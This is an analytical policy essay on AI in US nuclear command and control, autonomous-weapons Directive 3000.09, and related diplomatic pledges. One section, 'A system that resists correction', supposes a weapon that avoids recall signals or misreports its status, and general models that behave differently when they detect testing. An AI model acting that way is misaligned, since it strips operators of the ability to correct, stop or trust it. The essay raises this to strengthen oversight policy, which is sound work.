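The example follows a real incident from November 1979, when a training tape ended up in an operational American warning computer and caused a false alarm. Lin argued that an AI system responsible for combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape's data for a real attack, since a realistic tape contains the same data a real attack would produce. Recognizing the error required someone who could look outside the sensor data.

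His argument also applies to people. An officer who sees only the combined data is no better able to catch the mistake than the software is, while software that could check each radar station separately might catch it. Petrov had a similar advantage in 1983, when he drew on knowledge that did not come from the machine.

Automation bias makes people less likely to use that advantage. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), an article he wrote after leaving the military, Shanahan expected this bias to be strongest in a crisis, when time is short, the facts are ambiguous and stress is extreme. McDonnell and colleagues added that officers who work with a reliable system for years may stop examining its output critically, and that the President's staff may lose the ability to gather and analyze information without it. A more reliable system could therefore leave its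 users less able to notice its rare failures.

The evidence for this in nuclear command is indirect. McDonnell and colleagues relied on published research and two day-long workshops with experts, not on experiments with warning crews. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show how badly a crew can misunderstand an automatic system, but many more people take part in a nuclear alert than in air defense. People can also trust a machine too little. McDonnell and colleagues warned that operators who reject a correct picture of the battlefield may make poor choices, so simply training officers to distrust AI would not solve the problem.

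A false warning is more likely when a system operates in conditions unlike those in its training data, and nuclear crises are so rare that most of the available data comes from peacetime. McDonnell and colleagues gave the example of a headquarters that loses contact with several sensors. The cause could be a technical fault or the start of an attack, and an AI system might wrongly conclude that it was an attack. They also imagined a large cyberattack during a major war. Such a cyberattack would be a grave escalation in peacetime, but after thousands of deaths it might be an attempt to fight less violently. A system trained on peacetime data could miss the difference and recommend a nuclear response.

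Even a correct assessment can mislead a leader. In another of their examples, a leader asks whether the evidence suggests that a nuclear attack is "likely". The system treats any probability above 50 percent as likely and answers yes. The leader concludes that an attack is much more probable than the system has estimated, even though no component has failed and a human is fully in the loop.

In response to the risk of false warnings, the Defense Department says that "survivable and redundant sensors" provide high confidence in detecting and identifying an attack. Redundancy helps if one sensor fails, because the others will give different readings, but it helps less if the error arises when software combines their data, as in the example.

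The third weakness is how little time leaders have to decide. They could expect hours of warning when bombers were the main threat, but missiles cut this to minutes. McDonnell and colleagues feared that AI could cut it further if the United States, Russia and China each used AI to act faster than the others. A leader who believed that an enemy could disable the country's defenses within minutes might order a nuclear response before learning whether an attack extended beyond a single base.

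The Department of Defense has a good reply to this, which is that in the most plausible scenarios "there would be time for full deliberation", and that the United States does not rely on launching during an attack because enough of its forces would survive to respond afterward. If the President waits for the first explosions and none come, he or she will know the alarm was false, so the best response at 3:14 in the example is probably to do nothing.

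But the United States keeps the ability to launch during an attack, and the pledge does not restrict its use. Missiles in fixed silos create pressure to use that ability, because an enemy knows where they are and could destroy them on the ground. Lin pointed out that a country without such missiles would have less to fear from a mistaken warning, with or without AI. He took no position on whether the United States should give them up, but argued that nobody can judge the risk of a warning system apart from the weapons that depend on it.

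### AI that the President does not know about

Shanahan was more worried about AI in the systems around nuclear command than about AI inside it. Intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and planning tools all affect what leaders believe in a crisis. If an AI model misreads photographs of a missile base, an analyst may repeat the error in a report that may reach the President with no sign that AI was involved.

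He thought language models posed a more immediate risk than their distance from nuclear weapons would suggest, because government agencies were already trying them out. He wanted officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that help to develop nuclear options. This modest rule would make the pledge easier to apply. As written, the pledge arguably covers an intelligence report that is critical to informing the President, but a President cannot question AI's role in a report without knowing that AI was used.

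Shanahan also wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear power intended to build AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with what the head of US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces, had told senators six months earlier.

### What Strategic Command wants from AI

The command's leaders had wanted better information technology for years. General John Hyten, who led it in 2017, said that all of nuclear command needed modernizing and that the priority was a "21st century information architecture". His remark, which the Pentagon printed in its 2018 review, did not mention AI.

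In a written statement to the Senate in March 2025, General Anthony Cotton said his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He saw opportunities to move toward "adopting AI/ML [machine learning] into the nuclear systems architecture". He promised that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans", and then repeated the 2022 pledge. Hays (2026) quotes the statement in *On the Precipice*, a study of nuclear command for the Federation of American Scientists.

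Hays read Cotton's statement as a sign of growing momentum toward AI in nuclear command. The 2022 pledge appeared in a passage about accidents and did not mention AI, but Cotton made it a condition on a plan to use AI. That plan made the pledge's ambiguities more pressing, because software that accelerates a decision would probably be used in "informing" it, where the pledge is least clear.

### The case that AI could lower the risk

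Everyone cited here agrees that a computer should not decide to launch nuclear weapons, but they disagree about using AI for the tasks around that decision. There are good arguments for using it in some of them.

McDonnell and colleagues identified several ways AI could make nuclear weapons and their command systems safer. AI could find a faulty or compromised component before it reached a weapon, or notice an intruder on a command network. If an enemy destroyed some communications satellites, AI could quickly reroute messages through commercial or allied ones. A President who trusts that orders will still get through has less reason to launch early. Lin added that AI could strengthen human control by helping to screen the people who handle nuclear weapons, whose conduct, finances and health the Pentagon already monitors continuously. AI could also confirm their identities, for example by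 the way they walk.

The strongest claim is that AI could give leaders more time to decide. In the Cuban missile crisis, analysts alerted senior officials at least 36 hours after an American U-2 aircraft photographed Soviet forces on the island. McDonnell and colleagues suggested that an AI system might have shortened the delay. AI could also speed up the delivery of a launch order, so a President could wait longer before giving one.

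This seems to contradict the warning that AI will shorten decisions, though the same study makes both arguments. The effect depends on who gets the minutes that AI saves. If software identifies an attack two minutes sooner and the President uses those minutes to ask questions, the risk falls. If commanders build the faster assessment into their plans and expect a faster answer, the President gains no time. And if the enemy speeds up its attack, both sides may end up with less time than before.

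Saving time is most dependably useful early in a crisis. Finishing the study of photographs a day sooner leaves time for people to check the result and for diplomats to act on it. Once the alarm has sounded, however, saving even a minute may remove the only check. Cotton's word "accelerate" covers both cases, although their effects on safety are very different.

AI might also be used to present the case for restraint. McDonnell and colleagues described an idea from the researcher Jaganath Sankaran for a system that would present the case that no attack was happening when everyone feared one. They proposed a similar system for choosing a response, trained to avoid escalation, which could ensure that leaders always heard the case against attacking. In 1962 most of President Kennedy's advisers recommended actions that could have led to nuclear war, and very few argued against an attack on Cuba.

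The language models in Payne's games never chose a concession, so an ordinary model would probably be a poor choice for that role. Developers would have to train a system for restraint and test it under deadlines, and a rival who learned of its bias might try to exploit it. Still, when enough forces can survive an attack, mistakenly advising leaders to wait is less dangerous than mistakenly advising them to launch.

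Lin offered a way to sort such proposals. He considered an application less risky if mistakes have small consequences, if businesses are developing something similar, and if people have time to review the output and facts to check it against. He also considered it safer if the rest of the system can work without it and another safeguard can contain the damage when the application fails. He thought an application made more sense if it met more of these conditions, but he did not combine them into a score.

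Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out does well on this test, but the classification software in the false alarm does badly because an error could contribute to a nuclear war, the officer has two minutes, and no recordings exist of a real nuclear missile attack on the United States to test the software against. The public wording of the pledge does not distinguish between the two programs unless somebody decides that one is "critical".

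McDonnell and colleagues did not conclude whether AI would raise or lower nuclear risk overall, because too much depended on what each country built and how. That is reasonable for AI as a whole, but particular uses can still be judged. The evidence favors starting with maintenance, network security and intelligence work that is not urgent, rather than with decisions made in the minutes after an alarm.

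### Escalation that the pledge does not cover

The pledge covers only the use of nuclear weapons, but McDonnell and colleagues assumed that a nuclear war would most likely grow out of a large conventional one. Lin gave the example of an AI system allowed to attack satellites with non-nuclear weapons. Some satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so the side that lost them might think its nuclear forces were the real target. The AI would have no connection to nuclear command, so the pledge would not apply to it.

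The Department of Defense wrote in 2022 that advances in cyber, space, air and undersea capabilities would probably create "complex and unpredictable pathways for conflict escalation", especially where countries lacked shared experience and rules. It published the Nuclear Posture Review in the same volume as its National Defense Strategy. The review cited that strategy on the need to deter conventional aggression that could "escalate to nuclear employment of any scale".

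The department also promised guidelines for managing the risk, such as stress-testing weapons and command networks and building defenses that make it less attractive to strike first in space or cyberspace. It wanted talks with China on subjects including crisis communications and emerging technologies. These passages are more balanced than the 2018 AI strategy, which attributed instability to rivals. The posture review acknowledged that the United States might itself misread an adversary or "unknowingly cross" a threshold for nuclear use, and it proposed intelligence analysis, wargames and simulations to reduce that danger.

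Other parts of the review could increase the risk of escalation. The department wanted to coordinate nuclear and conventional planning, exercises and operations more closely. Kimball warned that this relied on aircraft and missiles that can carry either kind of weapon, so an adversary might not be able to tell whether a nuclear attack had begun. An adversary's AI warning system would have the same problem, with little data from real wars to draw on.

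The pledge also does not limit AI that helps to find another country's nuclear weapons. McDonnell and colleagues expected the United States to use AI partly for this purpose, including to track mobile launchers. They reported that Russian military planners already worried about whether they could strike back after an American attack. In December 2021 Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, said that a discussion of strategic stability should cover AI along with offensive and defensive weapons. A promise to keep humans in charge of American launches would not reassure him much, because he was concerned about whether Russia's missiles would survive.

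In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022, Congress required an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that detect and assess an attack. The Department of Defense confirmed in the posture review that it would commission one. The study could address what the pledge leaves unclear, because reviewers can examine a particular warning computer and find out whether it would pass on a false alarm. The department gave no deadline for the study and did not list AI or automation bias among its subjects.

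## Directive 3000.09: unintended attacks and the two meanings of losing control

Directive 3000.09 is the only binding rule among the nine documents. Its stated purpose is to reduce the likelihood and harm of failures that could lead to unintended engagements.

The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), was due to expire in November 2022 unless the department renewed it. The revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), came out two months after that date.

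### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive sorts weapons by what they do after a person switches them on, whether or not they contain AI. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has chosen. A missile sent against a particular flotilla of enemy ships is semi-autonomous, but a missile that finds and attacks any ship of a certain class is autonomous.

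Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning their operators can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This corresponds to Scharre's human "on the loop".

The rules do not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that a person steers by hand, or unarmed vehicles. In 2023 the department added an exclusion for autonomous systems that are not weapons. Software that recommends targets to a commander could fall under this exclusion, although software of this kind led two governments into nuclear war in *The Machine Beneath*.

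CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in 2026, argues that the definition should explicitly cover software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike. A drone that carries out such a decision is only the last step in the process. The argument comes from analysts who want the United States to adopt autonomy faster, so opponents of the weapons are not the only people worried about this gap.

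### Who has to approve a weapon

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before the military puts them into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

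The officials must verify seven points at each stage. Before development, these include whether the design allows for human judgment, limits attacks in time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, the officials also check test results, operator training and whether the legal review is complete. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

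Four kinds of weapons are exempt from senior review, though not from the general rules on testing and judgment:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or mass attacks, if they target only equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels, if they target only equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment

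Suppose these American rules had applied to both sides in the imagined strait.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Is senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Northern patrol drones | No, if they are unarmed | No |
| Northern radar jamming | Yes | No, because it is non-lethal force against equipment |
| Southern frigate's interceptors | Yes | No, if the crew can stop them, because they protect a crewed ship |
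| Northern shore battery's anti-ship missiles | Yes | Yes, if the battery chooses its own targets, because hitting a ship goes beyond intercepting an attack |

Only the shore battery would need review by the senior officials, and it fired after the exchange had begun. Ship defenses are exempt for a good reason, because a crew under missile attack may be dead before anyone can approve a shot. But a strict official could still send the frigate's system to review, because its officers had little practical ability to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage". The system launched at four seconds, and at fifteen they were still trying to understand the first alarm.

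The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels is new in the 2023 version. It is harder to justify because waiting for an officer's approval risks a machine rather than a crew. The exemption also covers encounters at sea between US and Chinese uncrewed craft, for which CNAS wanted the two countries to write rules.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need". The 2012 version did not let the waiver cover the legal review. The 2023 version dropped that restriction, although a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews. Lawmakers have drafted a provision that would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it and how long it will last, according to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals.

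### Human judgment without a human in the loop

Above all, the directive requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department has never defined "appropriate" in the directive. A commander could exercise judgment by approving each shot, or by studying an area, deciding that only enemy radars are likely to be there, and sending a drone to find and destroy them.

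Neither version contains the phrase "human in the loop," though people often attribute it to the directive. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the revision, pointed out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. It added that the phrase had never appeared in any Pentagon policy. That was true until October 2022, when the department used the phrase in its nuclear pledge.

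The difference is large in practice because the directive allows an autonomous weapon to select and attack targets after its last contact with a person, as long as people exercised enough judgment beforehand. Such a weapon may comply with the directive and still leave nobody able to react when the situation changes.

In 2023 the department also replaced "human operator" with "operator" in several places, including the definition of an autonomous weapon. The change is less alarming than it looks because the new glossary defines an operator as "a person".

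### Limits on time and area

A weapon must complete its attack within the time its commander and operator intended and, since 2023, within the area they intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing.

Suppose a drone has 40 minutes to destroy a radar inside a square ten kilometers wide. If it has not found the radar by then, it can request permission to keep looking. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it cannot receive an answer and has to stop. The 2012 text required a weapon only to "seek" more input before continuing, and a careless designer might have treated sending the request as enough. The 2023 text requires the weapon to "obtain" that input.

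These limits are among the directive's best safeguards because they work without a signal from a person and don't require a remote off switch that an enemy could take over. They also partly fill a gap in the Defense Innovation Board's footnote 85, which left room for weapons that nobody can recall. They help less against a flash war. The frigate fired its interceptors within seconds and close to the ship, well inside any limit its captain would have set.

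### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Most of the directive stayed the same, but several changes affect when a weapon counts as having gone wrong and how people can stop it.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence from testing and training | These measures "will ensure" that weapons work as expected | These measures "will provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Failure | Includes the inability to perform "as intended or designed" | Same, with a new statement on how much risk is acceptable |
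| Unintended engagement | Force that damages people or objects that operators did not intend to target | Force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target |
| Outsiders | "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" |
| Deactivation | Clear procedures for operators to switch functions on and off | Same, plus the "governable" principle and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
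| Lost contact | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles must not choose new targets | No separate rule |

The definition of failure covers many causes, including coding errors, failures in how people and machines interact, jamming, cyberattacks and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". In 2023 the department added that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and does not mean never attacking. This is reasonable, since any weapon that is fired could hit the wrong target. But the department did not say what level is acceptable or who decides.

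The new definition of unintended engagement no longer requires the force to result in damage, as the 2012 wording did. A missile fired at a friendly aircraft now counts even if it misses, so the department can learn from near misses as well as disasters.

The rule on lost contact may have changed less than it appears from the table. Under the 2012 directive, a drone that began choosing its own targets when its radio failed did not qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption. Since 2023, that exemption has excluded any weapon with an intended autonomous mode, so the same drone would still need senior review unless another exemption applied. But the 2023 directive no longer contains a plain instruction to designers about what must not happen when the link breaks.

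### Losing control to an outsider

The 2012 directive uses the phrase "loss of control" eleven times, three of them followed by "to unauthorized parties", which means hijacking.

The other eight passages refer only to "loss of control of the system". This is probably shorthand for the full phrase, although the words alone could also describe a weapon that stops responding to its operators' commands without outside interference. The first of the eight refers back to a paragraph with the full phrase, and several others call for anti-tamper devices and information security, which are defenses against intruders.

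The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the 2023 text. The Department of Defense wrote instead about outsiders "interfering" with a weapon, which covers more than hijacking because an enemy can blind a weapon or feed it false signals without taking command of it. But the revision also removed the eight ambiguous passages, the only ones that a reviewer could have read broadly enough to cover a system beyond its own operators' control. It replaced some with general references to "failures" and others with references to outside interference.

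### A system that resists correction

Neither version of the directive has a term for the second meaning of losing control, a system that its own operators cannot stop or correct. Several parts of the 2023 text would still apply to such a system. It would count as a failure because it could not perform "as intended or designed". If it contained AI, the "governable" principle would require the ability to disengage or deactivate it. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior review, the department must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors". A weapon that visibly failed to respond to an off switch during testing should therefore not pass.

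However, all these rules assume that the system will accept correction. With clear deactivation procedures, an operator knows what to do, but the software may still not comply. An armed version of the patrol drone that learned to stay where its recall signal was weak would come back every time testers recalled it in good reception. The directive calls for "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior" in testing, and a thorough tester might find the habit that way, but no rule requires testers to look for a system that avoids being corrected.

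The new sentence on acceptable risk adds to the difficulty because it measures success in minimizing failures by unintended engagements. A weapon that keeps firing after an order to stop would soon cause such an engagement, but the measure would not cover a weapon that fails to respond to recall or misreports its status and has not yet fired at anything.

The directive depends heavily on tests, but current general-purpose models give some reason to doubt that testing would be enough. Their output sometimes includes statements that they may be undergoing a test, and a system that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each.

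These models are becoming more closely connected to weapons, though they are not weapons themselves. In early 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic after the company refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Escalation and nuclear weapons

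Neither version of the directive contains the word "escalation" or "nuclear". The directive doesn't exclude nuclear weapons or set a special rule for them, so an autonomous weapon that carried one would presumably need the same approvals as any other.

The directive's failure to address escalation matters more, because it governs the weapons most likely to be involved in a flash war. It does help indirectly, since an unintended engagement can start a war, and weapons that rarely hit the wrong target will cause fewer wars. But the term "unintended engagement" covers only the choice of target. A strike on the target its commander intended doesn't count as one, even if the other side responds with a much worse attack.

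The directive mentions adversaries as a source of jamming, deception and countermeasures, which testing must take into account because they might make a weapon fail. None of the points that senior officials must verify covers how an adversary might interpret a weapon that works, or how the adversary's own automated systems might respond. Officials can still raise these questions, and the working group that supports them includes the Joint Staff's strategy and policy office, which is well placed to do so. Adding a point to the checklist would ensure that the questions are raised.

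### Human Rights Watch and the directive's defenders

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, credited the 2012 directive as the first detailed policy that any country had made public. Its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) welcomed the revised directive's additional design constraints and review requirements but called the update a missed opportunity, saying that the department had kept the waivers, left key terms ambiguous and made some of the definitions worse.

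Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office in charge of the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The department's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), also described the directive's core as unchanged and attributed the update to new technology, a reorganized department and a different security environment.

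Scharre defended the revision on practical grounds, telling Breaking Defense that under the old directive, officials knew that certain weapons needed a review but not whom to talk to or how to start one. He said the revision was "putting in place the mechanics to actually execute these review processes". According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders had also treated the review as a barrier to developing autonomous weapons at all.

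The two sides judged the revision against different aims. Human Rights Watch wanted firmer limits on what the military could build, which a clearer application process does not provide. Scharre's point is still strong, because a safeguard does no good if nobody knows how to use it. But clear procedures could make dangerous weapons easier to approve as well as to examine.

Outsiders cannot judge which effect has been larger. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson, asked which weapons had gone through the process, said the department could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system". The department could publish the number of weapons it has approved, rejected or waived through without revealing technical secrets, and this would show whether senior officials ever reject a weapon.

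### Advanced AI enters defense law

Congress came closest to addressing the second meaning of losing control in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the act requires the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee, through which senior officials will decide how the department should evaluate and govern advanced AI and reduce its risks. The committee's remit includes artificial general intelligence. In 2019, General Shanahan had told senators that the algorithms then in use were nowhere near general intelligence.

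The aim of reducing risk is broad enough that the committee could spend its time on cybersecurity or the risk of falling behind China. The requirement, as the institute describes it, is to make policy. No one has to show that a particular system will respond to correction.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the act for fiscal year 2027, which it finished in June 2026. The Arms Control Association reported that the draft would write the directive's review process into law, so the department could no longer drop it on its own authority. It would also spell out some of what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires:

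- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene in or end an operation
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of how the system selected its targets

The draft would also set up a repository of incidents, covering failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This could be valuable for a problem that shows up rarely and across many programs. The senators also assigned the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work against adaptive adversaries, in a year when the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

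These requirements are more specific than the directive's, but both rest on the assumption that a mechanism for intervening will work when somebody uses it. The same senators also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the draft was not an attempt to slow its adoption.

### The directive in late 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the new version to be consistent with a policy of adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

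The memorandum is also more direct about control than either version of the directive. It requires the government's national security AI to be "controllable", meaning that the government can monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". This comes close to the second meaning. A separate requirement extends the first meaning to suppliers. No company or adversary may be able to disable an AI system that the forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The military has an interest in weapons that a contractor cannot switch off during a war. But if a company discovered a dangerous fault, it could not shut the system down itself and would have to rely on the government to take corrective action.

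Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona questioned whether 90 days was long enough. In a June letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. He also warned that a foreign adversary might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause an incident, so that a host country would restrict or end American access to its bases or airspace. Such interference by an unauthorized party would target an alliance as well as a weapon. Other Democrats in Congress feared that the administration wanted to weaken safety procedures and human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

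The deadline was September 3, 2026. The January 2023 text was still the latest version that summer, and public reporting does not show clearly whether the department has since replaced it.

Meanwhile, the forces the directive governs are growing. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. According to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, an internal memo of November 30 set a date of October 1, 2027, for the command to begin initial operations. If the Pentagon met its September deadline, the first annual review of the new directive will be due at about the same time.

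## The 2023 Political Declaration and the nuclear pledge in diplomacy and law

The State Department presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague on February 16, 2023, three weeks after the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon helped develop the declaration, and most of its measures recommend American policy to other governments. At the summit, Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins called the American approach "responsible speed", according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law.

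By late October, no other government had publicly endorsed the text. American diplomats negotiated a new version, and on November 1 Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements. *How the United States Can Set International Norms* (Kahn, 2024) puts the number at 31 countries.

### What changed between February and November

The comparison below takes the February measures from Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* and uses the November text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

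| Subject | February 2023 (12 measures) | November 2023 (10 measures) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | States should keep humans involved and in control at every step that is critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use | No mention |
| Human judgment | Personnel should exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Personnel should exercise "appropriate care" |
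| Automation bias | No mention | Training should help to "mitigate the risk of automation bias" |
| Unintended behavior | States should build in the ability to disengage or deactivate a system | States should have "appropriate safeguards", with deactivation as an example |
| Exports | Talks should cover how to apply the measures to exported systems | No mention |

The sentence on nuclear weapons in the declaration's first text, from February 2023, repeated the promise that the United States, Britain and France had made in August 2022, but with "should" in place of "will". The sentence was one of the text's main proposals, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*.

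Depp (2024) explained in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that many endorsing states did not want to legitimize nuclear weapons by agreeing to limits on them. Depp was a researcher at CNAS, not a negotiator, but the explanation fits the list of endorsers. Austria, Ireland and Malta, which endorsed the second text, all belong to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Such governments might worry that a rule requiring human control of nuclear launches implies that a launch by humans is acceptable.

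Despite the objection, about 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" with almost the same nuclear sentence at the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024. China attended but did not sign, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The headline overstates what China refused, because the blueprint was not binding and banned nothing.

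Depp noted that removing the sentence would not change American policy much, since the Nuclear Posture Review already contained the pledge. But the February text was meant to get other countries to adopt the same standard, and the November text contains no commitment on nuclear command for them to adopt.

Depp considered the remaining changes improvements or very minor. Adding a mention of automation bias was an improvement. The removal of the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is harder to call minor, because it is the central standard of Directive 3000.09. The November text still calls for training so that people can make "context-informed judgments", but it no longer asks states to ensure that personnel exercise a particular level of judgment.

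### Unintended consequences and the off switch

The February text closely followed the Pentagon's "governable" principle in calling on states to build in the ability to detect unintended consequences and to stop a misbehaving system. The November text listed these abilities as examples of appropriate safeguards. A state could therefore endorse the declaration and field an AI weapon that nobody can switch off, as long as it considered its other safeguards appropriate. The November wording leaves room for such weapons, as the Defense Innovation Board had wanted to do in footnote 85.

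In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) explained the declaration paragraph by paragraph. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, had helped develop it. Steene and Jenks wrote that safeguards should be stricter when the possible consequences of a failure are more serious. This rule is sensible and would require very strict safeguards for a weapon that could start a war, but each state judges the consequences for itself.

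Their example of a safeguard is an AI system that monitors a space rocket and destroys it if something goes wrong, faster than a person could. This works because engineers know in advance what a failing rocket looks like. In the imagined strait scenario, the frigate's interceptors flew as they should, so an automatic monitor looking for malfunctions would have found none.

None of the measures in either version of the declaration mentions escalation. A US fact sheet that Steene and Jenks quote does mention it, but as something AI could help avoid by getting better information to leaders faster. Kahn worried more about the opposite effect. AI systems can work flawlessly in tests and then fail in real conditions, and a rival who sees the failure may take it for a deliberate act. The declaration's testing measures would reduce the number of such failures, but they don't give the rival a way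 to recognize one.

### Who endorsed and what they agreed to do

By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the declaration, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). They included most of America's closest allies and countries as varied as Libya, Malawi and Singapore. But of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, only the United States, Britain and France had joined.

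Endorsing the declaration creates no new duty under international law, as Steene and Jenks emphasized. An endorsing government promises to carry out the ten measures, announce its support, release "appropriate information" about its progress, and continue discussions with the other endorsing governments. It decides for itself what information is appropriate. The declaration requires no inspections, sets no deadlines, and includes no procedure for dealing with a government that ignores it. At their first meeting, in March 2024, the endorsing states planned three working groups.

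Campaigners for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons thought the declaration did far too little. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranked the February commitments "among the weakest" that any state had proposed in UN discussions. Because the United States opposed a new treaty and preferred to apply existing law, the campaigners also saw the declaration as a way to divert support from a treaty.

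Kahn defended the declaration as a confidence-building measure, an arrangement that helps countries understand each other's intentions and so avoid an accidental war. It covers all military AI, including the planning and intelligence software usually left out of talks about autonomous weapons. Kahn compared it to Cold War measures such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and advance notice of large troop movements, which worked because they reinforced one another.

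The declaration mainly connects governments that already trust each other, whereas the Cold War measures connected rivals and gave each side something it could use, such as a telephone line or the date of an exercise. Depp made a similar criticism, writing that talking only to those who agree "does little to change behavior". The declaration can still make allied systems safer and prepare common standards that rivals might later accept, but for now it does little about the risk of a clash between American and Chinese drones.

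### The decision and everything that leads to it

Versions of the nuclear pledge continued outside the declaration. Some cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also require people to take part in informing and carrying out that decision.

In the case Lin described, a warning travels from the sensors to the national leader without any person handling it. A promise that covers only the decision allows this, but a promise that covers informing the decision gives officials a reason to put a person at the earlier steps.

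The Arms Control Association has collected much of the wording used in the table below.

| Date | Statement or law | Key wording | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Senate bill on autonomous launch | No federal funds "may be obligated or expended" | Launch and target selection by autonomous weapons | Never became law |
| September 2024 | Seoul Blueprint for Action | "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" | Informing and executing the decision | Not binding |
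| October 2024 | US national security AI framework | Agencies may not use AI to remove a human in the loop | Informing and executing the decision | Binding on agencies, probably until June 2026 |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement | "affirmed the need to maintain human control" | The decision | Political statement |
| December 2024 | Section 1638 of the defense act | AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards | Executing the decision, checking orders, and the working of weapons | Statement of policy in a statute |
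| May 2026 | US report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference | Will "retain" a human in the loop | Informing and executing the decision | Declaratory pledge |
| June 2026 | Senate committee's draft defense act | Would prohibit the use of AI | The decision to launch or detonate | Still a draft in late October 2026 |
| November 2026 | Trump–Xi talks | No joint wording | Military decisions made with AI, according to a US official | Oral understanding |

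### The 2023 bill on autonomous launch

Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues proposed the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* in May 2023. The bill would have denied federal money for using an autonomous weapon without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or choose targets for one. House members of both parties backed the idea.

The senators defined their terms more carefully than the Pentagon had. They defined "meaningful human control" as human control over which targets a weapon selects and attacks, and over when, where and how it is used. This definition would have ruled out both a "dead hand" system that retaliates by itself and a launch in which a general gives the order but a computer picks the targets.

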